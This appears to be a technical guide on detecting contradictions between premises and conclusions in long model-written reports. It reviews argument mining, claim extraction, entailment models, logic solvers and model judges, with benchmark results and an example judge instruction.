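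*Argument mining* tools find the parts of an argument in a text and label their roles, but their "premise" label means something different. *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a position that someone could support or contest, and a premise as a statement that gives evidence or reasoning for or against a claim. By that definition, "the pilot cut costs by 18%" is a premise and the caution on page one is probably a claim. A detector that relied on these labels would put both statements in the wrong list.

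The accuracy figures from argument mining are still a rough guide to how difficult the task is. They use F1, which combines precision and recall into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Elguendouze and colleagues trained models to mark claims and premises in unlabelled text. The best one averaged an F1 of 0.878 on persuasive essays, close to the human score of 0.886. When they added election debates and web discussions, the best score fell to 0.782. Research reports are organised more like essays than debates, but they are much longer, and these models process at most 1,024 tokens at a time. The prompt for *AMELIA* (2025), a family of models for analysing arguments, includes the full text alongside the sentence to label, so the caution and the recommendation would both be in the model's input.

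Neither set of labels has a separate category for limits or definitions, so the scores don't show how well a model would find them. The reference material in *Super Research* sorts statements into facts, insights and global insights. This separates conclusions from evidence, but it also doesn't distinguish limits or definitions from other facts.

### The record for each claim

The table shows a record for each side of the contradiction in the pilot report. Square brackets mark words that the extractor added.

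| Field | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "A 40-person pilot cannot support any estimate of effect." | "Adopt the programme citywide, because the pilot cut costs by 18%." |
| Position | Page 1, from character 1,204 | Last page, from character 71,310 |
| Claim in context | A 40-person pilot [such as this one] cannot support any estimate of [the programme's] effect. | [The city should] adopt the programme citywide, because the [40-person] pilot cut costs by 18%. |
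| Role | Limit | Recommendation |
| Reason given | None | The pilot cut costs by 18% |
| Conditions | None | None |
| Confidence | Certain ("cannot", "any") | Certain (no hedge) |
| Whose claim | The report's | The report's |

The "reason given" field keeps the recommendation linked to its reason, which splitting at "because" would not have done. The detector can then compare the limit with both the reason and the recommendation.

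The extractor should copy the exact words that express conditions and confidence, because they affect how strictly to read the claim. *SciLens* (2026), a system that checks scientific claims against tables and figures, treats words such as "all", "only" and "highest" strictly, since one counterexample makes the claim false. It judges "usually" and "slightly" by the overall trend, and treats statistical terms such as "significant" as central when the claim relies on them. The "any" in the pilot report's caution should also be read strictly.

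The claim in context should be a full sentence. Verma and colleagues also tried breaking claims into a subject, a relation and an object. Three models, deciding by majority vote, scored an F1 of 0.864 at finding the sentences that contained claims. But when individual models broke those sentences down, the best one scored 0.79 for subjects, 0.60 for relations and 0.55 for objects. The human annotators also often disagreed about the relation, partly because it had to come from a fixed list.

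A program should check every quotation against the original text. Elguendouze and colleagues told their models to copy the text exactly and add only tags, but the models sometimes changed the wording, for example from "a couple of years" to "a few years". Stricter instructions and less random output did not fully solve the problem. If the program finds no exact match, it can reject the record and ask for a new one. Li and colleagues built a checker for stories that stores character positions with its quotations, so a person can go straight to both quoted passages.

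### How lost qualifiers create and hide contradictions

Dropping a few words can change the result of a comparison. In these invented examples, the extractor drops the words in the third column.

| Premise in the text | Later statement in the text | Words dropped | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The pilot cannot prove an effect." | "The pilot may have cut costs." | "may have", from the later statement | False contradiction |
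| "A 40-person pilot cannot support any estimate of effect." | "Costs fell by 18% in this sample." | "in this sample", from the later statement | False contradiction |
| "The evidence shows only that the programme may cut costs." | "The evidence shows that the programme cuts costs." | "only" and "may", from the premise | Real contradiction hidden |
| "The 18% saving applies only in this sample." | "The 18% saving applies citywide." | "only in this sample", from the premise | Real contradiction hidden |

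Language models often make changes like these when they reword text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different level of certainty from the original. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Larger models also changed certainty. When paraphrasing sentences from radiology reports, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% and GPT-5.4 changed 19%.

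Another model made these judgements, and people often disagree about small differences in certainty, so some of the changes are debatable. An extractor that copies most of the original wording should also change less than one that paraphrases. But instructions alone don't reliably prevent these changes. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning and certainty and add nothing unsupported, about 40% of paraphrases still changed.

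Summaries can also widen the scope of a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared how older models, including GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o, and human experts summarized medical articles. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion, such as a general claim in the present tense or a recommendation. In a separate test on abstracts, one study's results supported "the use of the Mediterranean diet", while a model's summary said that the diet "should be considered". A change like that would turn a finding into a recommendation and put it in the list of conclusions.

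Making the output less random has had mixed effects. At the least random setting, Peters and Chin-Yee found broad conclusions much less often, whereas Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. The studies used different models and measured different things, but an evaluator still can't assume that this setting preserves qualifiers.

One safeguard is to test whether each extracted claim follows from its source. Metropolitansky and Larson found that 99% of the claims Claimify extracted did. This test catches a dropped "may", because "the pilot may have cut costs" doesn't imply that it did. But it misses premises that extraction has made too weak to contradict a conclusion. For example, "The pilot had 40 participants" follows from the pilot report's caution but doesn't rule out the conclusions that the caution does.

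To catch weakened premises, an evaluator also has to check that the extracted claims cover everything in the source. Claimify's claims covered 87.6% of the verifiable details in the sentences tested. The later comparison should also use the original quotations, so that a qualifier lost in extraction can still affect the result.

### Contradictions that the lists miss

A detector can find a contradiction only if its lists include both the premise and the conclusion involved. If the extractor finds 85% of premises and 85% of conclusions, and its misses are independent, the lists will include both for about 72% of contradictions, and the comparison step cannot detect the other 28%.

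Comparing premises only with conclusions also misses contradictions within each list, such as two incompatible recommendations. Checking for these adds only 405 pairs to the original 375, since the 15 premises and 25 conclusions form 780 pairs in total.

The bigger loss is among the 360 claims marked as neither premise nor conclusion. The detector will never compare two of these claims, even if one in section 4 of the pilot report gives the number of participants as 40 and one in section 6 gives it as 60.

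Grouping claims by subject can recover some of these cases. Verma and colleagues link each claim to the task, dataset or method it mentions, which makes related claims easier to find. If the 400 claims fell into 40 groups of ten, comparing every pair within each group would take 1,800 comparisons. But only 59% of the sentences in their papers mentioned a task, dataset or method, and related claims can end up in different groups. In the pilot report, the caution is about "a 40-person pilot", while a recommendation that said only "adopt the programme citywide" might be grouped under the programme. A detector that uses subject groups should therefore still compare every premise with every conclusion.

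## Testing pairs and sets of statements with entailment models and logic solvers

Once the detector has lists of premises and conclusions, it must check whether any of them conflict. An *entailment model* is a classifier that reads two short texts and gives the pair one of three labels. *Entailment* means that if the first text is true, the second must be true. *Contradiction* means the two texts cannot both be true under the same interpretation. *Neutral* covers every other pair, including texts about unrelated subjects.

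Developers train an entailment model on pairs that already carry a label, usually one that people chose. The model reads both texts together and computes a score for each label, and the softmax formula turns the three scores into probabilities:

P(label) = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over the three labels

Scores of 2 for contradiction, 1 for neutral and −1 for entailment give contradiction a probability of about 71%. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the correct label. After training, the most probable label is the model's answer, and that label's probability is used as a measure of confidence.

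In this field, "premise" means whichever text comes first and "hypothesis" means the second, regardless of their roles in a document.

### How wording changes the label

The table pairs the pilot report's caution, "A 40-person pilot cannot support any estimate of effect", with six possible second texts. The labels are those a careful reader should give, and a model's labels may differ.

| Second text | Label | Reason |
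|---|---|---|
| "Adopt the programme citywide." | Neutral | The advice could rest on other evidence. |
| "Costs fell by 18% during the pilot." | Neutral | Both statements can be true. |
| "Records for 2,000 residents show that the programme cuts costs by 18%." | Neutral | The estimate comes from a different source. |
| "The 40-person pilot cannot show that the programme cuts costs by 18%." | Entailment | The caution rules out any estimate, including this one. |
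| "The 40-person pilot shows that the programme cuts costs by 18%." | Contradiction | It takes an estimate from the pilot. |
| "Adopt the programme citywide, because the pilot cut costs by 18%." | Contradiction | It relies on such an estimate without saying so. |

The last row, the report's recommendation, is the hardest to label. A model that treats the 18% as a plain record of what happened will answer "neutral". An evaluator can use the "reason given" field to rewrite the recommendation as "The 40-person pilot shows that the programme cuts costs by 18%", but the evaluator has then decided, before the model sees the pair, that the report treats the 18% as evidence of the programme's effect. If the report mentioned the figure only as background, the rewrite would create a contradiction that isn't in the text, so someone has to check any flag against the original quotation.

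### From sentence pairs to long documents

Research on contradictions began with single pairs of sentences. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, trace this approach to datasets from 2005 and 2015, and its extension to whole documents to about 2021 and 2022. Well-known training sets from the earlier period, such as SNLI (2015) and MNLI (2017), contain isolated pairs, so a model doesn't learn from them to look for an exception in the next paragraph.

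The simplest way to apply a pair model to a long document is to score every pair of sentences. This skips no pair, but it is slow and produces many false alarms. A faster method uses *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, to find pairs that are likely to be related. It then scores each sentence only against its nearest neighbours. This method may never score a premise against the conclusion that contradicts it if the two use different words.

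An evaluator who wants one verdict for each premise or document also has to combine the scores. Averaging them can hide one real contradiction among hundreds of harmless pairs. Taking the highest score avoids this, but each extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. If a model wrongly flags 2% of harmless pairs and its mistakes are independent, comparing a premise with 25 conclusions has a 1 − 0.98^25 chance of producing at least one false alarm, or about 40%. With 400 sentences, the chance is over 99.9%.

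Recent systems keep the retrieval step but give the difficult judgements to a language model. Some still use an entailment model as a filter.

### LegalWiz: an entailment model and a language model

*LegalWiz* includes a detector as well as the rules for planting contradictions. Its test collection is 50 synthetic legal documents about a fictional aerospace company. The detector works in four steps:

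1. For each sentence, it keeps up to five similar sentences, judged by their embeddings.
2. An entailment model, BART-large-MNLI, labels each pair.
3. Pairs labelled "contradiction" go to GPT-4o, and so does any pair where the entailment model's confidence is 0.7 or lower. Only confident "neutral" and "entailment" pairs drop out.
4. GPT-4o decides whether the two sentences contradict each other and gives its own confidence. A formula then combines the two answers.

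The formula counts each "contradiction" as 1 and any other answer as 0, then takes an average weighted by confidence. The detector flags the pair if the result is above 0.5, so when the two models give different answers, it uses the one with higher confidence. For example, if the entailment model answers "contradiction" with confidence 0.95 and GPT-4o gives another answer with confidence 0.80, the score is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54, and the detector flags the pair. This weighting makes sense only if the two models' confidence figures are comparable, which an evaluator would need to test.

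The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Detector | Real contradictions found within a document (of 38) | False alarms | Found between documents (of 51) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model only | 31 | 52 | 34 | 178 |
| GPT-4o only | 29 | 10 | 45 | 96 |
| Both | 34 | 4 | 39 | 20 |

The entailment model found most of the contradictions, but most of its flags were wrong. Adding GPT-4o removed over 85% of those false alarms. However, the test covered only 406 pairs, made up of the detectors' own flags and the planted contradictions. The true recall may be lower than the figures show, because they leave out any natural contradiction that every detector missed.

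The detector would also miss the contradiction in the pilot report, because it discards sentences of fewer than ten words and "A 40-person pilot cannot support any estimate of effect" has nine.

### CLASH: a search in two stages

In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) described a detector that uses language models throughout to find contradictions in collections of workplace policies. They planted 100 contradictions in 100 documents from a local government and 50 in 43 documents from the University of South Florida, then tested the detector on both sets. The local government's documents contain 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs.

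The first stage looks for pairs of clauses that may contradict each other. GPT-5 mini adds a sentence to each clause explaining what the clause does and whom it covers, since "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about holidays or purchases. It also writes a clause that would contradict the original. For the pilot report's caution, this might be "The 40-person pilot gives a reliable estimate of the programme's effect", which is closer to the recommendation's reasoning than the caution is. The system ranks other clauses by their average similarity to the original and the contradicting clause, and keeps the top 25.

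This left about 31,000 local government pairs. GPT-5 mini then screened them, keeping any pair it judged a plausible contradiction. That left 490 pairs, including 92 of the 100 planted contradictions. For the university, 844 pairs remained, including all 50 planted contradictions.

The added sentence raised the share of contradictions for which the top 20 results included the right clause from 74% to 98% in the university's collection, but only from 80% to 81% in the local government's.

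In the second stage, a language model rereads each remaining pair of clauses along with the five clauses before and after each. Sami and colleagues compared this with showing the model only the two clauses, and with using an entailment model instead.

| Second stage | Local government: found (of 100) | False alarms | F1 | University: found (of 50) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
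| Entailment model (DeBERTa-v3-base) | 62 | 41 | 0.611 | 38 | 74 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.1, two clauses only | 81 | 29 | 0.771 | 43 | 29 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.1, surrounding clauses too | 76 | 5 | 0.840 | 43 | 6 | 0.869 |

Including the surrounding text cut false alarms by about 80% in both collections, but it also caused the model to miss five contradictions in the local government's collection. Policies often state a general rule in one clause and an exception in the next, and the model can recognise the exception only if its input includes both clauses. The abstract reports an F1 of at most 0.340 for the alternatives, but the entailment model scored that low only on a third collection, of confidentiality agreements.

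The true number of false alarms is probably higher than the table shows. When the detector matched a planted clause with the wrong partner, Sami and colleagues usually left the pair out of the count. Of the 490 local government pairs, 92 were planted contradictions and 214 counted as harmless. The remaining 184 could not count as false alarms.

The detector also found five contradictions that nobody had planted. In one, a university regulation denies employees without permanent status the right to file a grievance over their dismissal, while another allows it if the university has misapplied a regulation. Another example is debatable. One rule requires employees to be "in pay status" to receive a raise, and another gives people returning from unpaid leave the raises they missed, but the two are compatible if an employee who has returned is in pay status again.

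Two of the five came from a set of federal personnel policies with no planted contradictions, where a vote among four models and a manual check reduced 30 candidates to those two. Real contradictions are rarer in ordinary documents than in test collections, so a larger share of the flags there will be wrong.

### False alarms per document

The number of false alarms a detector raises depends on how many pairs it checks. The 400-claim report from the previous section has 79,800 pairs in total, of which 375 consist of one premise and one conclusion. If nearly all the pairs are harmless, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless pairs would raise about 1,600 false alarms if it checked every pair and about 8 if it checked only the premise-conclusion pairs.

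79,800 × 0.02 = 1,596 false alarms

375 × 0.02 = 7.5 false alarms

Suppose the report contains three real contradictions and both approaches find all three. Precision is then about 0.2% when the detector checks every pair and 29% when it checks only premises against conclusions. A person could review ten or eleven flags in a few minutes, but few people would read 1,599. The detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 80,000 to produce only one false alarm across all the pairs.

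The results from Sami and colleagues suggest that a 2% false alarm rate is realistic for a strong language model. When given the surrounding clauses, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged as contradictory 5 of the 214 harmless local government pairs (2.3%) and 6 of the university's 506 (1.2%). The entailment model wrongly flagged 19% and 15%, which would produce between 55 and 72 false alarms in 375 pairs. All the pairs in the study had already been selected for looking contradictory, so error rates on ordinary pairs should be lower.

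### Why pairs are not enough

Some contradictions need three or more statements. Suppose that the pilot report contains these:

1. "The city should adopt the programme only if the trial of 2,000 residents found a saving."
2. "The trial of 2,000 residents found no saving."
3. "The city should adopt the programme."

Any two of them can be true together.

| Statements | How they can all be true |
|---|---|
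| 1 and 2 | The city should not adopt the programme. |
| 1 and 3 | The trial found a saving. |
| 2 and 3 | The city should adopt the programme despite the result. |
| 1, 2 and 3 | They can't. |

A perfect pair model would therefore detect no contradiction. The detector's lists might not help either, because the second statement is an ordinary finding that the extractor may have marked as neither premise nor conclusion.

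He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that this gap exists for arbitrarily large sets. They also show that a conflict can depend on every statement in a long chain. For example, a report might list supplier A as cheaper than B, B as cheaper than C, and so on to Z, and then list Z as cheaper than A. Removing any one of the 26 comparisons would make the rest consistent.

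Checking every group of three statements quickly becomes impractical. The 400 claims form about 10.6 million triples, and even the 15 premises and 25 conclusions form 9,880. It is better to test the whole set at once and then find the statements responsible for any contradiction.

### Finding the conflict with a solver

A *satisfiability solver* is a program that takes a set of logical formulas and searches for a way to make all of them true. To use one, a language model first translates the statements into formulas. Let A stand for "the city should adopt the programme" and S for "the trial found a saving". The three statements become:

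1. A → S (if A is true, S is true)
2. ¬S (S is false)
3. A

Statement 3 makes A true, so statement 1 makes S true, but statement 2 makes S false. No combination of truth values satisfies all the statements, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

A real report would contribute many other formulas, such as P for "the pilot had 40 participants". Many solvers can return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the formulas that cannot all be true together. As *LTLGuard* (2026) points out, a core may be minimal or merely smaller than the original set. To make it minimal, a program removes one formula at a time and reruns the solver. If the remaining formulas still cannot all be true, the removed formula stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. This removes P and keeps the three statements that a person needs to read.

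A solver can also produce an entailment model's three labels. If the premises and the conclusion can't all be true together, the label is contradiction. If the premises and the negation of the conclusion can't all be true together, the label is entailment. If both combinations are possible, the label is neutral. The evaluator should first check that the premises are consistent with each other, because inconsistent premises would meet the conditions for both contradiction and entailment.

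Some solvers, including Z3, also handle arithmetic. If the pilot report says that salaries make up 45% of the department's budget, overtime 40% and equipment 25%, any two of those shares fit within 100%, but all three add up to 110%. The solver can detect the contradiction if it has a rule that the categories don't overlap.

The need for such rules is a serious limitation. In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) argue that a formula represents a sentence only relative to a vocabulary, the intended meanings of its symbols and a set of background rules. Suppose a model translates the pilot report's caution as "the pilot supports no estimate" and the recommendation as "adopt the programme, and the pilot cut costs by 18%". The solver will find these compatible. To detect the contradiction, it also needs a rule that citing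 the pilot's saving as a reason for citywide adoption counts as using the pilot to support an estimate.

The same problem arises with legal texts. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), Z3 labelled a substantial share of the pairs neutral because the formulas didn't contain enough information to prove entailment or contradiction. Solvers are therefore better suited to explicit conditions, quantities and dates than to limits on what evidence can show.

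### Errors in translation

The solver's answer is reliable for the formulas it receives, so most errors come from the translation. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates translations that fail to run from those that run but have the wrong meaning. A failure to run is obvious, but a wrong meaning can hide or create a contradiction without warning. For example, "only if" in statement 1 means A → S. If the model writes S → A instead, the three formulas are consistent and the solver misses the contradiction.

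Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, measured how often models correctly translate single sentences into formulas. They first corrected the reference formulas, about 42% of which were wrong in the parts of the two datasets they examined. When given the vocabulary to use, the best of three models, Gemma 4 31B, matched the corrected reference for 74.2% of the FOLIO examples and 86.0% of the MALLS examples. On sentences with only one defensible reading, it matched 82.7% and 93.9%. The other two models scored between 58.5% and 68.0% on the full sets.

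These were not the strongest models available in 2026, and a frontier model would probably do better, but small error rates add up over many statements. If each translation independently had a 93.9% chance of being right, all three translations in the example would be right only 83% of the time, and all the translations in a set of 40 only 8% of the time. Many of those errors would not affect the result, but an evaluator can't tell from the solver's answer alone which ones would.

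Long sentences are even harder to translate. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) found that translations by three small models matched the reference 66% to 74% of the time on standard tests, but only 23% of the time on sentences written to contain 7 to 10 logical predicates. A recommendation with several conditions could easily be that complex.

Clark and Katz's own system checks a model's translation of each sentence into a logical formula. It uses a hand-built English grammar to derive the sentence's possible meanings, and a solver then tests whether the formula is equivalent to one of them. On three sets of reasoning problems, every answer was correct when the system had approved all the translations. But it answered only 26% to 70% of the problems, because it left a problem unanswered if even one translation was not approved. The test sentences were also much simpler than those in a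 typical report.

Statements are easier to translate into logic when they come from a fixed set of questions. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) asked models several related questions about the same case, translated the answers into logic and used a solver to find conflicts for the model to repair. They report that 91% to 95% of the translations were accurate, although they describe a sample of 100 cases and their table covers 160. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of cases with consistent answers rose from 56% to 94%. Part of that increase is automatic, because the system changes an answer to "unknown" if two repair attempts fail.

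An unsatisfiable core may result from a faulty translation, so an evaluator should check it against the text. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a system that does this for logic puzzles. When the solver finds no solution, the system sends the minimal core back to the language model, which compares it with the original problem and revises the formulas. For a report, the evaluator would also retrieve the quotation behind each formula in the core, so a person can check both the translation and the contradiction.

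### Finding joint conflicts without translation

He and colleagues avoid translation by using a language model in place of the solver. The model takes a group of statements and outputs only whether they are consistent. If the full set is inconsistent, the method splits it in half and tests each part. If one half is inconsistent on its own, the method searches that half further. If the halves conflict only when combined, it keeps one fixed while narrowing down the other, then does the reverse.

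The number of questions grows roughly with k × log₂(N), where k is the number of statements in the conflict and N is the size of the set. Finding a conflict of three statements among 40 takes about 16 questions, compared with 780 to test every pair or 9,880 to test every triple.

He and colleagues then remove just enough statements to make the set consistent. They compared this search with asking a model to pick the largest consistent subset in one step, using sets of roughly 30 claims. On sets built from VitaminC, a collection of claims with small factual edits, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 97% of the valid claims with the search but only 57% in one step. On FEVER, where conflicts are often easier to see, it kept 96% with the search and 98% in one step.

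An evaluator checking a report can run the search without the deletions, since the aim is to show people the conflict. The experiments don't show how well the method finds conflicts among three or more statements. Every planted conflict in the VitaminC sets was between two claims, and those in FEVER were between a claim and the evidence against it. The method also depends on the language model answering correctly every time, and one wrong "consistent" can send the search to the wrong half.

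## Asking a language model to read the whole output

The simplest way to look for contradictions is to give a language model the full text and ask whether it contains any. A language model prompted to evaluate another model's output is called a *model judge*. It needs no lists, pairs or formulas, and its input includes every exception and revision in the text, however far these are from the passages they affect.

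### The first tests on whole documents

*CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) tested this method on 891 news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories. GPT-4 wrote sentences that contradicted something in a document, and a program either inserted one of them or replaced the original sentence with it. After human annotators checked the results, 449 documents contained a contradiction and 442 did not. In one of the contradictory documents, a novel is first described as the result of a promise to a dying man, and later as the result of a bet between two friends.

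GPT-4 flagged 8% of the contradictory documents when prompted for only a "yes" or "no", and 39% when also prompted for quotations as evidence. The table shows the results for the second task. Its last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Contradictory documents flagged | Flagged with the right quotation | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 36% | 6% |
| PaLM 2 | 83% | 34% | 76% |
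| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 17% | 26% |
| Llama 2 | 95% | 14% | 98% |

These models are now old, but two further results still help in designing a judge. When the prompt said that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences, GPT-4 included the planted sentence 70% of the time, compared with 16% for a random choice. When the prompt pointed out one of the two conflicting sentences, GPT-4 found the other 77% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore recognise many contradictions that it didn't report when asked an open question. An evaluator who already has a list of premises can give the judge the full text with one premise at a time and ask what conflicts with that premise.

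People also found the open task hard. On a sample of 150 documents, half of them contradictory, human readers flagged 36% of the contradictory ones and quoted the right sentence in 27%. GPT-4 scored 35% on the same sample. Each document had only one reader, who may have lost track of details in the longer texts.

In the five-sentence task, GPT-4 found 88% of conflicting numbers and 85% of direct negations, but only 61% of changes in someone's opinion. A reversed assessment in a report, such as calling software "too unreliable for daily use" and later "a dependable choice", is most like a change in opinion.

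The documents were also short, at most 2,200 tokens (roughly 1,700 words). Length made little difference within that range, but this result doesn't show whether it would matter in a 12,000-word report.

### Why the quotation has to be right

PaLM 2 flagged more than twice as many contradictory documents as GPT-4, but quoted the right sentence in slightly fewer of them. Llama 2 flagged almost every document, so it usually labelled the contradictory ones correctly without having found the contradiction.

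Suppose a judge reads the pilot report and correctly answers "yes", but quotes "Costs fell by 18% during the pilot" and "Overtime rose in the year before the pilot". A council officer who checks these sentences will see that they are compatible, dismiss the warning and adopt the programme without learning of the conflict with the caution on page one. An evaluator should therefore count this as both a missed contradiction and a false alarm.

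Tan and colleagues turned this idea into three measures. Let E be the set of sentences in the answer key and Q the set that the judge quotes. For each contradictory document:

- Evidence hit = 1 if Q contains every sentence in E, and 0 otherwise
- Evidence precision = number of sentences in both E and Q ÷ number in Q
- Evidence recall = number of sentences in both E and Q ÷ number in E

The first measure alone would reward a judge that quoted the entire document, so the evaluation also uses precision. Recall gives partial credit to a judge that finds one of two planted sentences.

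They ran GPT-4o on the *CONTRADOC* documents. It flagged 76.3% of the contradictory ones, and in 70.3% of those its quotations included the planted sentence. The overall hit rate is the product of the two:

0.763 × 0.703 = 0.536

The judge appeared to detect about three quarters of the contradictions but located only about half. It also flagged 40% of the clean documents.

The measures are flawed for these documents because the answer key contains only the planted sentence, while the judge is told to find "mutually contradictory sentences". A judge that correctly quotes both sides can therefore score at most 50% on evidence precision, and one that quotes the planted sentence and an irrelevant one gets the same score. For conflicts between premises and conclusions, the answer key should contain both sentences, and a hit should require both.

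*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for environmental law enforcement, has a much stricter rule. An answer passes only if it identifies exactly the contradictions in the answer key and explains the main conflict in each. Reporting a contradiction in a case that has none is an immediate failure. This rule works when the answer key is complete, but in a long report with planted contradictions, a judge could fail for finding a real one that nobody had planted.

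### Finding more than one contradiction

A judge may stop after the first contradiction it finds. To test this, Tan and colleagues joined pairs of *CONTRADOC* documents, producing 224 texts with two planted sentences each. With a single prompt, GPT-4o never quoted both planted sentences. It quoted two sentences on average, enough to cover the two sides of one contradiction.

Their remedy is called redact-and-retry. A program deletes the sentences the judge has quoted and repeats the same question with the remaining text until the judge answers "no". The judge then receives a final prompt containing all the quoted sentences and picks out those that are truly inconsistent.

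Without the final prompt, GPT-4o quoted both planted sentences in 35% of the joined documents, but it quoted almost eight sentences per document. With the final prompt, it quoted 2.5 sentences per document and found both planted sentences in 5% of them. On the original documents, which had one planted sentence each, the full method raised the hit rate only from 53.6% to 57.1%.

The final prompt contains the quoted sentences but not the document, so the judge can't look up what they refer to. It also has the judge identify inconsistent sentences without keeping them in pairs. A better final check would keep each pair together and include the text around each sentence.

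Deleting both quoted sentences causes another problem when one premise conflicts with several conclusions. If the judge first quotes the pilot report's caution and the recommendation, the program deletes both. The executive summary may also rely on the 18%, but the judge can no longer see the caution it contradicts. For this task, the program should delete only the conclusion.

### ConStory-Checker's four stages

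ConStory-Checker, which Li and colleagues built to check stories in ConStory-Bench, works in four stages that an evaluator can adapt to reports.

1. **Extraction by category.** The judge works through the story with separate prompts for five categories: timeline and plot, characters, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style. Each prompt defines several types of error and lists signs to look for. The closest to a broken premise is "Established limitations being ignored when convenient for plot". For each suspected error, the judge gives a quotation, its location, the conflicting passage and that passage's location.
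2. **Pairing.** The judge compares the extracted passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. This stage is meant to remove false alarms.
3. **Evidence chain.** For each contradiction, the judge records its reasoning, the quoted evidence and the type of error.
4. **Report.** The results go into a file with a fixed format, so that a program can count the errors.

For the pilot report, the first-stage categories would be the ways of breaking a premise: exceeding a limit, changing a definition, dropping an assumption, reversing an assessment and overstating confidence. Given the prompt about limits, the model would extract the caution and the recommendation. In the second stage, the judge would label them contradictory. The third stage would record that the recommendation uses an estimate that the caution rules out, and the fourth would store both quotations and their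 positions.

ConStory-Checker requires a conflicting passage only "if applicable", because some errors in stories, such as an abandoned plot thread, don't have one. A contradiction between a premise and a conclusion always involves two passages, so the evaluator should reject any alleged contradiction that doesn't quote both. The checker also doesn't distinguish mistakes from deliberate contradictions, such as a surprise ending. The equivalent in a report is an announced revision, which the instructions need to exclude.

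Using separate prompts can also produce duplicate reports of the same conflict. For example, the pilot report's recommendation exceeds a limit and is stated more confidently than the evidence allows, so two prompts could flag it. A program can merge results that quote the same two passages.

The value of detailed instructions for each category seems to depend on the judge. Sami and colleagues tried adding 20 to 25 lines of guidance about the suspected type of contradiction when verifying pairs of policy clauses. On the local government's policies, the small model Llama-3.2 went from finding 6% of the contradictions to finding 68%, but GPT-5.1 dropped from 76% to 74%. On the university's policies, the guidance caused so many extra false alarms that two mid-sized models did worse overall.

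A second check is also useful only if the judge rejects some pairs. When Phi-4, one of those two mid-sized models, read the local government's clauses without their surrounding text, it rejected none of the 306 pairs that counted towards its score, although 214 were harmless. With the surrounding text, it wrongly confirmed only nine pairs, but it also confirmed fewer real contradictions, 65 instead of 92.

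Tan and colleagues got mixed results when they asked each judge to review its own answer. GPT-4o flagged 14% of clean documents instead of 40%, while its hit rate fell only from 54% to 49%. Llama 3.2 90B's hit rate fell from 41% to 20%.

### An instruction for premises and conclusions

The example instruction below combines these changes but is untested. An evaluator could run it once for each category by shortening its first sentence.

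> Read the whole report, including notes and appendices. List every sentence that sets a limit, defines a term, makes an assumption, assesses something or rates the strength of evidence. For each one, look for recommendations, verdicts, actions or summaries anywhere in the report that break it. For each conflict, quote the premise and the conclusion exactly, give their locations, and explain in one sentence why both cannot be true or cannot both be followed. Also quote exactly any passage that revises or withdraws the premise, or write "none". Do not report a pair if the report openly revises the premise, the two statements apply under different conditions, one of them is an option the report rejects, or one is only another person's view. Do not report factual errors, weak arguments or differences of emphasis unless they also break a stated premise. Report every conflict, even if several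 break the same premise. If there are no conflicts, answer "none".

For the pilot report, a good judge would return this result:

- Premise: "A 40-person pilot cannot support any estimate of effect." (page 1)
- Conclusion: "Adopt the programme citywide, because the pilot cut costs by 18%." (last page)
- Explanation: The recommendation uses the pilot's result as an estimate of what the programme would do across the city, which the premise rules out.
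- Revision: none

The judge might also report "Costs fell by 18% during the pilot" from a results table in section 4. A second check should reject this report because the sentence only records a result.

To check a contradiction that the first judge reported, the evaluator starts a new conversation and gives the model the two quoted statements, a few sentences from around each, and any revision that the first judge quoted. The evaluator asks the model to read the statements charitably and answer "contradiction" only if they conflict on every natural reading. Leaving out the first judge's explanation may help, since a persuasive one could lead the model to agree without examining the quotations.

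Asking the judge for a revision makes use of its access to the full text. Suppose the sentence about billing records for 2,000 residents appeared in section 6, far from both the caution and the recommendation. A checker given only the text around those two passages would miss that sentence and confirm a false contradiction, unless the first judge had already quoted it.

### How well newer judges do

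In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (October 2026), Liu, Xue and colleagues tested a much newer judge, OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-6-sol, on the same 891 *CONTRADOC* documents. They compared it with five *decision models*, which choose from a fixed set of answers and give a probability for each, but don't write explanations.

Under their definition, a text is logically inconsistent if two parts are incompatible, if it contradicts an earlier statement, or if its conclusion conflicts with "its own premises, assumptions, calculations, or stated reasoning steps". The instructions exclude factual errors and unsupported claims.

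The study also used 755 reasoning chains (step-by-step answers to arithmetic, reading and inference questions) from a collection called ROSCOE. Human annotators had marked 89 of them as contradictory, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right 88% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of contradictory texts flagged and the share of clean texts passed, on which guessing scores 50%.

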